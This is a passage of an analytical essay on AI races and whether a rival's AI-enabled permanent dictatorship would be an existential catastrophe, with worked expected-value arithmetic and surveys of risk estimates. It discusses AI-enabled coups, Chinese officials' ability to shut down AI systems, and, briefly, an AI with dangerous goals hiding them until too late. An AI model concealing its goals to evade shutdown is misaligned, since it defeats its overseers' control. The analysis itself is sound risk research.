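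The comparison between China and the United States is also weakened by how respondents were recruited. The American and British respondents came from the online service Prolific, and the others came from Positly. Samples from the two services can differ greatly even within one country. 39% of Americans on Prolific were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of a sample of Americans on Positly. Some of the gap may therefore reflect who signs up to answer surveys. Careless answers are another possible cause. When the hell statement was considered alone, 18–20% of the Prolific samples agreed with it, compared with 51–57% of the Positly samples, and many of those who agreed contradicted themselves on the other questions. According to the essay, people hurrying through a survey may also treat such a statement as little more than a chance to express disapproval of evil.

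A gap of about five percentage points is thus weak evidence about the two publics, and even weaker evidence about their rulers, because the CCP doesn't choose its leaders at random from the population. The same essay says the party replaced Mao's fanaticism with pragmatic technocracy, and names only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. Taken at face value, the survey is mostly a reason to keep permanent power away from everyone. If a dictator were picked at random from the public, the chance of getting one who would want to create a hell would be about one in six in China and one in eight in the United States.

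### Dictatorship at home

OscarD assumes that a lead for the United States would be a lead for liberal democracy. Several commenters in the LessWrong discussion doubt this. One argues that whichever group controlled a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in its own country, which would destroy the checks and balances that make a democracy work. Another thinks earlier American administrations might have kept behaving democratically out of inertia, even with overwhelming power, but considers the current one much more willing to push the limits of what is allowed.

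An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power in which AI does much of the work that used to require willing people. A president who wanted to ignore an election result would need far fewer accomplices if AI systems that obeyed him personally controlled the weapons and staffed the ministries. The head of an AI company might seize power in a similar way if the government depended on systems that the company secretly controlled. Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear the same loss of human restraint in a rival state, but that loss does not depend on the state being a rival.

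A democracy still starts with some advantages. The essay on fanaticism argues that an autocrat who wants total control need only strengthen the controls already in place, while a would-be dictator in a democracy must first dismantle courts and elections and overcome people's expectation of liberty. It also attributes 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, 30% to authoritarian ones and less than 3% to democracies. But there were few democracies for much of that period, and the essay says many of its classifications are uncertain.

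A count by type of regime can also hide what democracies do abroad. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian scholar recalls the 1965–66 massacres in Indonesia, which killed between 500,000 and a million people and which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. The reply in the essay's defence is that democracies commit such crimes by evading their own safeguards, and that a free press, courts and elections later help to expose and correct them. Another commenter finds this too convenient, since Marxists also say that communist atrocities betrayed communist principles.

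The reply seems right that the institutions differ, since a party that has abolished independent courts has none to evade. But the correction in this case consisted of declassifying documents decades later, which did nothing for the people who had died. And an AI-enabled coup would remove the institutions that make correction possible. Democracy is therefore a good reason to think one's own side is less likely to create a permanent dictatorship, but it wouldn't make that dictatorship any better if one arose.

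The two powers might also differ in how much of the world they would want to rule. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggests that Americans regard their values as universal truths, whereas a Chinese AI might regard Confucian thought as good for China and leave foreigners to their own ways. On this view, an American winner would be more likely to impose one system on everybody. Another participant notes that the United States mostly let other countries go their own way even when it had extreme military dominance. It was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and didn't try to conquer the world. Neither observation is strong evidence of how a state with superintelligence would act, because it could rule other countries far more easily.

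### Who would stop a dangerous AI?

Some people think the CCP's obsession with control could be an advantage. A party determined to keep power has good reason to fear a superintelligence that might take it. If the greatest danger is AI that nobody controls, that fear might lead the party to act sooner than an elected government reluctant to interfere with private companies.

Victor Shih, an expert on China's political system, gives some support for this in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He says party leaders worry that somebody inside or outside the party will use AI to usurp its power, so for them "developing the brakes is just as important as developing the AI itself." He expects that in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI, they will place people who can stop the systems. He is "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek's headquarters can already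 shut the AI down, because every major Chinese internet company has such people.

The party might not use these brakes in time against an AI with dangerous goals of its own. When Patel asks what would make the party use them, Shih's example is AI that produces material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors can remove it. An AI with dangerous goals might write nothing subversive until it was too late. Officials would also need to hear about a problem before they could act on it, and China has often punished people who revealed real dangers, so an engineer there might have nobody safe to tell. Shih adds that the party still wants to develop AI and will spend heavily on it.

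OscarD thinks a Chinese lead would make a loss of control more likely, because he believes fewer people in China deeply understand the risks of misaligned superintelligence. He also expects any Chinese lead to be narrow, so that both countries would race recklessly, whereas America might gain a large enough lead to slow down. He grants that state control could reduce racing among China's own companies, but thinks this effect is fairly weak. A commenter on LessWrong quotes a 2024 report by Concordia AI, which counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI and found that the work was growing. Some people outside one-party states also want to slow down, including Amodei, who has called for slower progress.

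How much safer the rival would have to be for its lead to be better depends on its chance of ending up free. Suppose that losing control of AI means extinction, and return to the example in which one's own lead is worth 33 and the rival's 16.8, before counting that risk. If the rival were certain to keep control of its AI, its lead would be better only if one's own side had less than a 51% chance of keeping control. If the rival had a 90% chance, the threshold would be 46%. The party's brakes would therefore have to make an enormous difference to the risk. But if the rival's chance of ending up free were 40% rather than 20%, its lead would be worth 27.6. If it were also certain to keep control, its lead would be better if one's own side had less than about an 84% chance.

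## Where the probability of the regime drops out and where it returns

The comparison of an American and a Chinese lead used several probabilities, such as the chance that each side would stay free, but not the chance that the rival would win. As with the house fire, the chance of the rival winning normally doesn't affect how bad its win would be.

### Why unlikely catastrophes are still catastrophes

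Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what follows if it happens, and a change in its probability, p, doesn't by itself change what follows. So someone who halves their estimate of p should halve the existential risk they attach to the regime but still classify it the same way.

Bostrom calls the risk of extinction from an asteroid or comet "real but very small". To cause extinction, the object would probably have to be more than a kilometre across, and one that size hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years. If astronomers tracked every such object and found none on a collision course, the risk would fall almost to zero, but an impact that killed everyone would still be an existential catastrophe.

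Even an impossible event can count as an existential risk. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which physicists now know was impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because people at the time could not be sure. The risk was existential because of what they feared would happen, however unlikely they thought it was.

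In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom classifies disasters by how many people and generations they affect and how badly. A short-lived global tyranny would have to last far longer to count as existential, however likely it was.

Both sides of the public debate could use this point. If Bauschard is right that a small lead in AI wouldn't bring military domination, the regime is less likely than Amodei fears, but it would be no less terrible. Likewise, someone who proves that China is about to take the lead hasn't shown whether its rule would destroy most of the future's value.

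The argument works for most of the definitions. If only extinction counts, the regime does not qualify at any probability, because its subjects are alive. If an existential catastrophe is the loss of the best future still possible, an inescapable regime qualifies even if the takeover was 99% likely, because the better future was still possible until it happened. If the takeover had become inevitable before it happened, humanity would have lost its potential at that earlier point.

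On the ex post definition, whether the regime is an existential catastrophe depends on how much value it actually destroys. If a takeover that had seemed a one-in-a-million chance led to permanent misery, it was an existential catastrophe. People living through it might be only 99% sure of that, but the 99% is the chance that the regime will last *given that it has begun*. Someone could accept that figure whether they thought a takeover very unlikely or almost certain.

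### The exception for a regime that is nearly certain

Expected-value definitions, by contrast, measure how far an event lowers the expected value of the future, which already accounts for the chance that the event will happen. If everyone expects the regime, the expected value already reflects most of the loss before the takeover begins. Similarly, a company's share price may hardly move when the company announces a bankruptcy that investors had expected for months.

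Let N be the value of the future without the regime and D its value under the regime, with extinction at 0 as before. Before anyone knows whether the regime will come about, the expected value is

pD + (1 − p)N

Once it is certain that the regime has come about, the value is D. The loss is the difference between the two, which simplifies to

(1 − p)(N − D)

and the share lost is

(1 − p)(N − D) / [pD + (1 − p)N]

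The table uses the invented scale, on which N is 60 and D is 6. The last column repeats the calculation for a milder regime worth 20.

| Probability of the regime beforehand | Expected value beforehand | Value lost | Share lost | Share lost if the regime is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 59.9 | 53.9 | 90% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 54.6 | 48.6 | 89% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 33 | 27 | 82% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 47% | 17% |
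| 0.99 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 2% |

At a threshold of 50%, the regime worth 6 stops counting as an existential catastrophe when p reaches 8/9, or about 0.89. The regime worth 20 stops counting when p reaches 0.5. A regime worth 1 would count until p reached about 0.98.

A regime worth 0 would count at every probability short of certainty. The expected value beforehand would be (1 − p)N, and all of it would be lost, so the share lost would always be 100%. Extinction is also worth 0, so even near-certain extinction remains an existential catastrophe, because it would remove all the remaining expected value, however little that was. The exception for a very probable regime exists only because life under it is worth something.

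If the regime is worth less than 0, the formula fails once p is high enough. If D is −20, the future's expected value falls below that of extinction when p passes 0.75. Beyond that point, any event that makes the future slightly worse qualifies as an existential catastrophe, the same fault that appears when a free future is worth less than extinction.

The exception makes little difference to the present debate. Raising p from one in a thousand to one in two lowers the share lost only from 90% to 82%, and few people would put the chance of the regime at 89%. The exception would matter to a fatalist, or to people who see a rival close to victory.

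Greaves makes the general point while discussing existential eucatastrophes, events that greatly increase the future's expected value. She writes that if a bad outcome is already very close to certain, its arrival would not count as an existential catastrophe, but its failure to arrive would count as an existential eucatastrophe. At p = 0.99, the regime's arrival would lower the future's expected value by about half a point, while its defeat would raise it from about 6.5 to 60. At p = 0.5, arrival would lower the expected value by 27 points and defeat would raise it by 27, a change of 82% in either case.

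These figures also show why it would be dangerous to tell a government facing a 99% chance of the regime that the regime would be "not an existential catastrophe". The half point is only the loss from the regime going from 99% likely to certain. Preventing the regime, if that were still possible, would gain more than 53 points, about as much as would have been lost if it had come as a complete surprise.

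### Old catastrophes

The exception is most awkward once the regime exists. Greaves imagines that a permanent totalitarian lock-in occurred in 2010 and that everyone has known about it since. If someone asks in 2023 whether it was an existential catastrophe, the evidence already includes the lock-in, so p is 1 and the loss is zero. The lock-in would seem not to qualify, however bad it was, because everyone already knows it happened. Greaves calls this the "problem of old catastrophes".

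Greaves compares it to a well-known puzzle about scientific evidence. On a standard account, evidence supports a theory to the extent that learning it would make the theory more probable. But once scientists are certain of the evidence, they can't learn it again, so it seems to support nothing. Greaves expects any good answer to this puzzle to work for catastrophes too. She doesn't give one, but there are two obvious candidates.

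One option is to judge the event from an earlier date. Greaves suggests that the lock-in was an existential catastrophe relative to the evidence people had before it occurred or became bound to occur, even though it is not one relative to 2023. If those people had thought the lock-in 10% likely, it destroyed 89% of the expected value.

The difficulty is choosing the date, especially if a rival wins gradually. Suppose the probability of the regime starts at 10% and rises in steps to 50%, 74%, 89%, 98% and finally 100%, as the rival builds better AI, wins over its neighbours and defeats its last opponents. Each step removes at most about 41% of the remaining expected value. If an existential catastrophe requires a loss of 50% in a single step, none occurs, even though the future's expected value falls from 54.6 to 6.

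It would be absurd to conclude that nothing catastrophic happened, so the natural answer is to judge the whole rise to power as one event. Greaves's version of the definition based on objective chances allows this, because it compares the future's expected value at two dates. That value fell by 89% between the first date and the last. But someone has to choose the dates, and a historian who started from the point when the rival's victory was already 90% likely would reach a different verdict.

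Christensen (1999), in *Measuring Confirmation*, identifies another weakness in relying on the past. A man wondering whether deer live in a wood finds deer droppings and becomes almost certain that they do. He then finds an antler, which barely changes his confidence. If the strength of evidence depends only on how much it raised his confidence when he found it, the droppings are strong evidence and the antler is almost worthless. Had he found the antler first, the reverse would be true.

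A regime could raise the same problem. Suppose that in March its robotic police become able to crush any revolt, and in June its surveillance becomes able to prevent any revolt from starting. Either alone would have been enough to lock the regime in. Judged from just before each event, only the change in policing is a catastrophe, and if the order were reversed, only the change in surveillance would be. This is easier to accept than the verdict on the antler, because the second change made no difference. But we then can't tell which technology is more dangerous from which one is called a catastrophe.

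The other repair is to compare N with D directly. Christensen similarly proposes measuring evidential support by comparing how probable a theory is if the evidence is true with how probable it is if the evidence is false. In his example, a fair die has landed out of sight. The chance of an odd number is 2/3 if the number is low (1, 2 or 3) and 1/3 if it is high (4, 5 or 6). Learning that the number is low should therefore support "odd" by the difference, 1/3, however confident someone already is that it is low. On the standard measure, the support drops to about 0.003 once that confidence reaches 99%.

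Christensen shows that his measure equals the standard one divided by the probability that the evidence is false. Doing the same for the regime means dividing the loss, (1 − p)(N − D), by 1 − p, which leaves N − D. At p = 0.99, for example, the loss is 0.54, and dividing it by 0.01 gives 54, which is 90% of N. That share is the same at every probability, so p drops out again.

This repair makes the verdict depend on what would have happened without the regime. *A problem for the alternative difference measure of confirmation* (2013) objects to the same kind of dependence in Christensen's measure. Two pieces of evidence might make a theory equally probable if true, yet receive different scores because the theory's probability would differ if they were false. Similarly, two regimes could both be worth 6, but only one might count as an existential catastrophe, because the other replaced a worse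 future. This may be a serious fault in a measure of evidence, but it is less troubling for catastrophes, since losses are always measured against an alternative.

It does, however, allow probability to matter indirectly. If the regime is 99% likely, the remaining 1% may consist of unusual futures, perhaps ones where only a nuclear war that ruins everyone could stop the rival. If those futures have an average value of N = 10, the regime's loss is 4 out of 10, and it no longer counts as an existential catastrophe. The argument that p is irrelevant assumes that N and D stay fixed as p changes, and that assumption can easily fail when the regime is nearly certain.

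Comparing N with D is still the better fix for most purposes, because it matches what people mean when they ask whether the regime *would be* an existential catastrophe. But N should be the value of the future that was still possible before the rival became nearly unstoppable, and anyone who makes this comparison should state that definition of N.

### When bad news looks like a catastrophe

Expected value also falls when people learn that things are worse than they thought. Greaves explores this in a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance forms and reasonably hopes to win within its members' lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the dictatorship permanent, and only its inner circle knows this. The question is whether everybody finding out would be another existential catastrophe.

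Suppose the public believes there is a 20% chance that the regime is locked in, with a future worth 6, and an 80% chance that the resistance will soon restore a future worth 60. The expected value is then 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 60, or 49.2. If people see conclusive proof of the lock-in, the expected value falls to 6, a loss of 88%. The discovery would then appear to be an existential catastrophe, even though it only revealed damage that the lock-in had already done.

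This result comes from conditioning, which means adding a fact to one's evidence and revising all other probabilities to fit it. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which means working out what would follow if the event happened, without changing anything that came before it. For example, conditioning on a barometer's fall makes a storm more likely, because the fall is evidence of a storm. But pushing the needle down by hand would not change the weather, so imaging leaves the probability of a storm the same. Huber proves in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that, in causal models without loops, imaging gives the same probabilities as an intervention such as pushing the needle.

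Applying imaging to Secret lock-in means supposing that documents reporting the lock-in appear on everyone's desk, whether or not it is real. The documents are accurate in the 20% of cases where the regime is locked in and misleading in the other 80%, where the resistance can still win. The expected value remains 49.2, so the discovery isn't a catastrophe. It would lower the value only if the documents themselves did damage, for example by persuading rebels who could have won to give up.

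The same difficulty came up in an online discussion of the paper by Cotton-Barratt and Ord. One reader pointed out that if someone's estimate of the probability of a fatal comet strike rose from low to nearly certain, the change of mind would meet the definition of an existential catastrophe. Another replied that people could then keep the future's expected value high by refusing to investigate such risks. Someone answered on the paper's behalf that its definition uses objective probabilities for this reason. One can think of these as the probabilities that a well-informed but imperfect outside observer would assign. Such an observer would already know about the comet, so the public's discovery would not change the future's expected value.

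Greaves is not greatly troubled even by conditioning's verdict. Any effort to make people less likely to discover a lock-in would probably also make them less likely to learn that the regime was weak, so the verdict wouldn't justify spending money to prevent the discovery. Imaging is still preferable, because it separates what an event causes from what it is evidence for.

Neither conditioning nor imaging solves the problem of old catastrophes. If everyone already knows that the regime exists, supposing that it exists changes nothing under either method, because both calculations include the factor 1 − p, which is then zero.

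### Other probabilities that affect the verdict

A low p doesn't prevent the regime from being an existential catastrophe, but several other probabilities can.

The chance of escape once the regime exists matters most. If escape would quickly return people to a future worth 60, and the chance of escape is q, then the future under the regime is worth 6 + 54q. At a threshold of 50%, the regime counts as an existential catastrophe only if q is below about 44%. This calculation does not depend on how likely the takeover was. One person might think the regime has a 1% chance of arising and a 1% chance of falling, while another puts both at 60%. Only the first should call it an existential catastrophe, although the second thinks the regime is far more likely to arise.

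Some evidence should change both estimates. Cheap robotic soldiers that never disobey would make it easier for a rival to conquer the world and harder for its subjects to revolt. Someone who learned they were coming should raise p and lower q. The regime would then seem both more likely and worse, but it would seem worse only because escape was less likely.

The chance of other disasters matters too, because it affects N. The figure of 60 assumed a 75% chance of a future worth 80 and a 25% chance of extinction. If the chance of avoiding extinction without the regime were only 15%, N would be 12, and a regime still worth 6 would lose exactly half. If that chance were any lower, the regime wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50%. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* takes this reasoning further. On some assumptions, the danger of extinction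 is already high enough to make the future's expected value low. If "unrecoverable" only means unlikely to recover, humanity might already be in an unrecoverable state. That is a good reason to be suspicious of any sharp line, but a pessimist of this kind should say that the regime has little expected value left to destroy, which is different from saying that it would be tolerable.

Uncertainty about which moral view is correct also affects the verdict, and that uncertainty would remain even after the takeover. The regime's subjects could eventually find out whether escape was possible, but after a thousand years they could still disagree about whether a comfortable life without freedom was worth 6 or 50.

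### Why "the rival wins" has no single verdict

The most common description of the danger, "the rival wins", is also the least precise. It covers the regime and several other futures that differ greatly in value, so the value of the rival winning depends on how likely each future is.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey provided the standard rule for such cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains. It applies to any event that could come true in several ways, provided the ways don't overlap and cover every possibility. The value of the event is the average of their values, each weighted by its probability given the event:

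value of E = sum of [value of E₁ × P(E₁ | E)], [value of E₂ × P(E₂ | E)], and so on

Suppose the rival's victory would bring a 10% chance of the regime (worth 6), a 50% chance that the rival leads but doesn't rule (worth 50), and a 40% chance that it becomes free (worth 58). The victory is then worth 0.6 + 25 + 23.2, or 48.8, a loss of 19% compared with 60. If the three chances are instead 70%, 20% and 10%, the victory is worth 20 and the loss is 67%. Two people could therefore agree about the value of every possible future and about how likely the rival is to win, yet disagree about whether its victory would be an existential catastrophe.

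A sensible policy can turn a broad event into an existential catastrophe by making it rarer. In 20 of 100 equally likely futures, say, the rival wins peacefully and leaves others alone, and in 5 it conquers the world and sets up the regime. With the same values as before, its victory is worth 41.2 on average, a loss of 31%. Then other countries improve their own industries, which prevents 15 of the 20 peaceful victories but none of the conquests. The rival now wins in only 10 futures, and half of those victories lead to the regime. Its victory is now worth 28 on average, a loss of 53%.

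"The rival wins" is thus less likely than before but now counts as an existential catastrophe, even though the chance of the regime is still 5% and life under it is no worse. So lowering an event's probability leaves its classification unchanged only if all the ways it could happen become less likely in the same proportion. They hardly ever do for an event as broad as winning an AI race.

Describing the event more narrowly avoids the problem. Everyone gives almost the same verdict on "a rival takes permanent control of the world and keeps most people in misery," however likely it is. A narrower description also resolves an awkward feature of Secret lock-in. If the public's evidence before the takeover suggested that any dictatorship would have an 80% chance of falling soon, "a dictatorship takes over" would lower the expected value only from 60 to 49.2, or by 18%, so it would not be an existential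 catastrophe relative to that evidence. Greaves thinks that a takeover that is in fact locked in should count even if its subjects have good reason to hope. It does count, with a loss of 90%, if the event is "a dictatorship takes over and nobody can remove it."

A description can be too narrow. "The rival wins, and a week later an asteroid kills everyone" describes an existential catastrophe, but it gives no reason to fear the rival. Each added detail also makes the event less likely. In the original example of 100 futures, the rival won in 25 but set up the regime in only 5. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe doesn't automatically support the other steps. Someone who bases the probability on evidence that the rival might win, but bases the verdict of existential catastrophe on a description of permanent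 misery, is talking about two different events.

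## From the verdict to risk estimates and decisions

The judgement that the regime would be an existential catastrophe doesn't say how much existential risk it adds. To work that out, someone needs the chance that a rival takes control of the world, the chance that its control is permanent if it does, and the chance that a permanent regime would be bad enough to destroy most of the future's value:

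overall risk = P(control) × P(permanent | control) × P(bad enough | permanent control)

If these are 10%, 30% and 60%, the overall risk is 1.8%. This is the chance of an existential catastrophe, calculated on the assumption that the regime would be one. Concluding from it that the regime is too unlikely to be existential is therefore a mistake.

Each probability has to take the earlier steps as given. Suppose there is a 50% chance that robot armies that never disobey become possible. If they do, a takeover has a 20% chance of happening and an 80% chance of being permanent if it happens. If they don't, those chances are 2% and 10%. Averaging each step separately gives an 11% chance of a takeover and a 45% chance of permanence, which multiply to about 5%. The correct answer is 8.1%, because most takeovers happen in worlds with robot armies, where they are more likely to be permanent.

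The event also needs a narrow description, such as "a rival takes permanent control and rules badly". The broader event "a rival takes control" might, on average, destroy too little value to count as an existential catastrophe, in which case it would seem to add no existential risk.

### From 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 330

Stephen Clare published a chain of probabilities of this kind in a 2024 article on stable totalitarianism for 80,000 Hours. He put a 10% chance on somebody inventing an AI system that gives whoever controls it a decisive edge. He then put a 3% chance on a totalitarian state getting such a system first, or the first state to get one becoming totalitarian, and a 1% chance on that state making its rule perpetual. The product is 0.003%, which he gave as 1 in 30,000.

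80,000 Hours has since updated the article in response to feedback. The revised calculation, which covers roughly the next century, gives a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that a leader or group tries it, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage and succeed. Multiplying these gives 0.3%, or about 1 in 330.

The estimate rose about a hundredfold, even though no single factor rose much more than eightfold. That is a good reason not to rely heavily on either figure, and Clare says he is very unsure of all his inputs. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), he puts the chance at "much less than 1%", which is consistent with both calculations.

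The meaning of the steps also changed. The original calculation required a totalitarian state, while the revised one allows any leader or group to make the attempt. This answers a critic who asked whether the regime might start as a democracy or even a corporation, but it makes the new figure a less suitable estimate of the danger from a rival. 80,000 Hours lists several routes to stable totalitarianism, including a would-be dictator who uses AI to destroy a democracy from within and an international institution that falls into the wrong hands. If a foreign rival accounted for half of the 0.3%, its share would be about 1 in 640. Neither calculation has a separate step for how bad the regime would be.

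The 5% chance of success is low partly because Clare expects the rest of the world to resist. The 0.3% estimate would be higher without that resistance, so it doesn't show that resistance is unnecessary.

That 5% applies only if entrenchment is possible and somebody tries it. It could easily be mistaken for the overall chance of stable totalitarianism, especially because Caplan's overall estimate is also 5%. An older version of the 80,000 Hours article reported Caplan's estimate as a 5% risk of "perpetual totalitarianism", although he required only a thousand years of rule. His estimate is 16 times as high as Clare's, but the two aren't directly comparable, because his covers a period ten times as long and counts much shorter regimes.

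### Control of part of the future

In response to Clare's original estimate, a reader studying ideological fanaticism argued that a regime could matter without controlling everything. He agreed that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control even most of humanity's future. But he thought the chance was much higher, perhaps above 1%, that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a substantial part of it and cause astronomical suffering.

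He also doubted that other countries would unite against such a regime, since autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s. He guessed that autocracies produce 20–25% of the world's output, and a naive extrapolation would give them the same share of the future. Another reader thought today's autocracies were too loosely allied to cooperate like that, because they share no ideology and might fall out as the victors of the Second World War did. The extrapolation is crude because it assumes that none of these governments reforms and that AI leaves the balance between countries roughly as it is. People worried about an AI race reject the second assumption.

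His main point is still right, and it shows why the label "existential" can mislead. Suppose a regime controls a quarter of the future and destroys nine tenths of the value there. It destroys 13.5 of the 60 points, or 22.5%, which is too little to count as an existential catastrophe. If such a regime has a 1% chance of arising, the expected loss is 0.135 points. A 1 in 30,000 chance of a regime that rules everything and destroys 54 points gives an expected loss of 0.0018 points, about a seventy-fifth as much. A list limited to existential risks would include only the second regime, even though the first has the larger expected loss.

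Severe suffering could also make partial control an existential catastrophe. The free three quarters of the future would be worth 45, so the regime's quarter would have to be worth −15 to bring the total down to 30. Life under the regime would have to be about as bad as life elsewhere was good. That is extreme, but the reader had that kind of regime in mind.

### What published risk figures count

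People often quote AI risk as a "P(doom)", the probability that AI leads to some terrible outcome. They disagree about what "doom" includes, and many published figures leave out the dystopian regime.

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In its main question, given in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the group asked for the probability of future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". A second version added "within the next 100 years", and a third specified that the outcome came from "human inability to control" advanced AI.

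It is unclear whether the regime counts. Most people would have lost all political power, but the rulers are human, so someone could reasonably deny that the *species* had been disempowered. The version about an inability to control AI plainly excludes a rival whose systems do exactly what it wants. It is also hard to say whether disempowerment under a comfortable regime would be "severe", and moral views differ on whether such a regime would be an existential catastrophe.

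In September 2026, AI Impacts published its newest results, from a survey it ran in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, the median answer to the main question was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled the three versions, the mean was 18.2%, and 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%. The near-identical means suggest that few respondents were thinking about a human dictatorship that kept control of its AI, or that few read the wording closely.

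About 10% of the invited researchers replied, and Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The choice of respondents can affect the results a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked people attending an event at Harvard nearly the same question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The attendees had chosen to come to a talk about AI risk, and the wording differed slightly, so this is poor evidence that the public is three times as worried as researchers.

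Other figures sound similar but measure different things. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. His estimate resembles the survey's median of 10%, but it excludes dystopias in which humanity survives and covers a much shorter period. The newspaper's summary shortens the period further, to "this decade".

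An MIT panel of 272 experts judged that the centralisation of power through AI had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But the panel's definition of catastrophe covered much more than existential catastrophes. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, it included a million deaths, losses of $100 billion, and civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A country could suffer any of these and recover within a generation.

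The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares the predictions of experts and skilled forecasters, has asked about AI killing at least 10% of the world's population, as reported in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. That question would not cover a rival taking over the world without much bloodshed, however long it ruled, but it would cover an AI disaster that killed a billion people, even if humanity fully recovered.

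| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Does it include the regime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median 10% | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Unclear |
| Hubinger, above 10% | Extinction | Next decade | No |
| MIT panel, above 10% | Serious harm from centralised power, by a much lower standard | By 2030 | Yes, along with far milder events |
| Caplan, 5% | World totalitarian government lasting at least 1,000 years | Arises within 1,000 years | Yes, along with much shorter regimes |
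| Clare, 0.3% | Totalitarian rule that nobody can remove | About a century | Yes, whoever the rulers are |

Adding or subtracting these figures would be a mistake. Hubinger's 10% for extinction and the survey's mean of 18.3% came from different people and cover different periods, so the difference of 8.3 percentage points isn't the chance of a dystopia that humanity survives.

A writer on LessWrong argues that a P(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe. Many people use "doom" only for extinction and the worst kinds of survival, but Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also covers a future in which humanity keeps the solar system while AI takes nearly everything else in reach. Someone who thinks such a future is 70–78% likely, and extinction or worse 20% likely, could truthfully report a P(doom) of 20%. The writer suspects that some people defend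 a low P(doom) and let listeners assume that humanity is also unlikely to lose most of its potential.

The arithmetic is right, but the example depends on a demanding view of what the future could be. One commenter objects that most people judge outcomes against the present and wouldn't put the loss of distant galaxies in the same class as everyone's violent death. Another points out that AI systems might be worthwhile successors, in which case the loss of potential could be small. The gap between the two numbers is easier to accept in the case of the regime, which could keep billions of people in permanent misery on Earth and still fall outside a P(doom) that covered only extinction.

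Some figures are also conditional on somebody building AGI. A contributor to the EA Forum discussion *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* has yet to see a good argument that "p(doom|AGI)" is low. Someone who expected governments to ban AGI could agree and still think doom unlikely overall.

### A race that trades one catastrophe for another

Arguments about an AI race usually involve at least two existential risks. Racing might make the regime less likely, because the rival would have less chance of getting ahead, but it might also make extinction more likely, because developers would have less time to make their systems safe.

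Suppose that without racing there is a 10% chance of the regime and a 10% chance that AI causes extinction. The remaining 80% leads to a future worth 60. The expected value is

0.80 × 60 + 0.10 × 6 + 0.10 × 0 = 48.6

Now suppose that racing halves the chance of the regime to 5% but raises the chance of extinction to 18%. The expected value becomes

0.77 × 60 + 0.05 × 6 + 0.18 × 0 = 46.5

Racing is worse by 2.1 points, even though it halves the chance of an existential catastrophe under the rival. Preventing the regime gains 54 points and causing extinction loses 60, so reducing the chance of the regime by one percentage point justifies at most 0.9 percentage points of extra extinction risk. A reduction of five percentage points therefore breaks even if the chance of extinction rises from 10% to 14.5%.

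The break-even point depends on how bad the regime would be.

| Value of the future under the regime | Largest rise in extinction risk worth accepting to cut the regime's chance from 10% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 3.3 points |
| 6 | 4.5 points |
| 0 | 5 points |
| −20 | 6.7 points |

The eight-point rise in the example would be justified only if the regime were worth less than −36, which means suffering on an enormous scale.

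The calculation doesn't use the label "existential catastrophe". At a threshold of 50%, a regime worth 29 qualifies and a regime worth 31 doesn't, but the break-even rise is 2.6 points for the first and 2.4 for the second. A government that minimised the total chance of existential catastrophe would sometimes choose badly. If racing raised the chance of extinction by 4.8 points, the total chance of either catastrophe would fall from 20% to 19.8%, but so would the future's expected value, from 48.6 to about 48.4. If the government used a threshold of 90%, which the regime narrowly misses, it would count only extinction and refuse to race even when racing was clearly better.

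The assumption that racing halves the chance of the regime needs its own evidence. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put America's total computing power at ten times China's and said the advantage was growing. A country that far ahead may gain little by hurrying. If racing lowered the regime's chance only from 10% to 8%, it would justify at most 1.8 points of extra extinction risk. Racing could also make a dictatorship at home more likely. If it added two points to the chance of a home-grown regime worth 6, the break-even rise in extinction risk in the original example would fall from 4.5 points to 2.7.

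*China won't win the AI race*, a LessWrong post, says that carefully chosen parameters can produce a "sloppy" argument for racing if the countries can't coordinate. It adds that people who make this argument seldom show the regret they should, or try hard enough to make coordination possible. The complaint is fair, because comparing only two options can't show that both are bad.

### A simulation of the race

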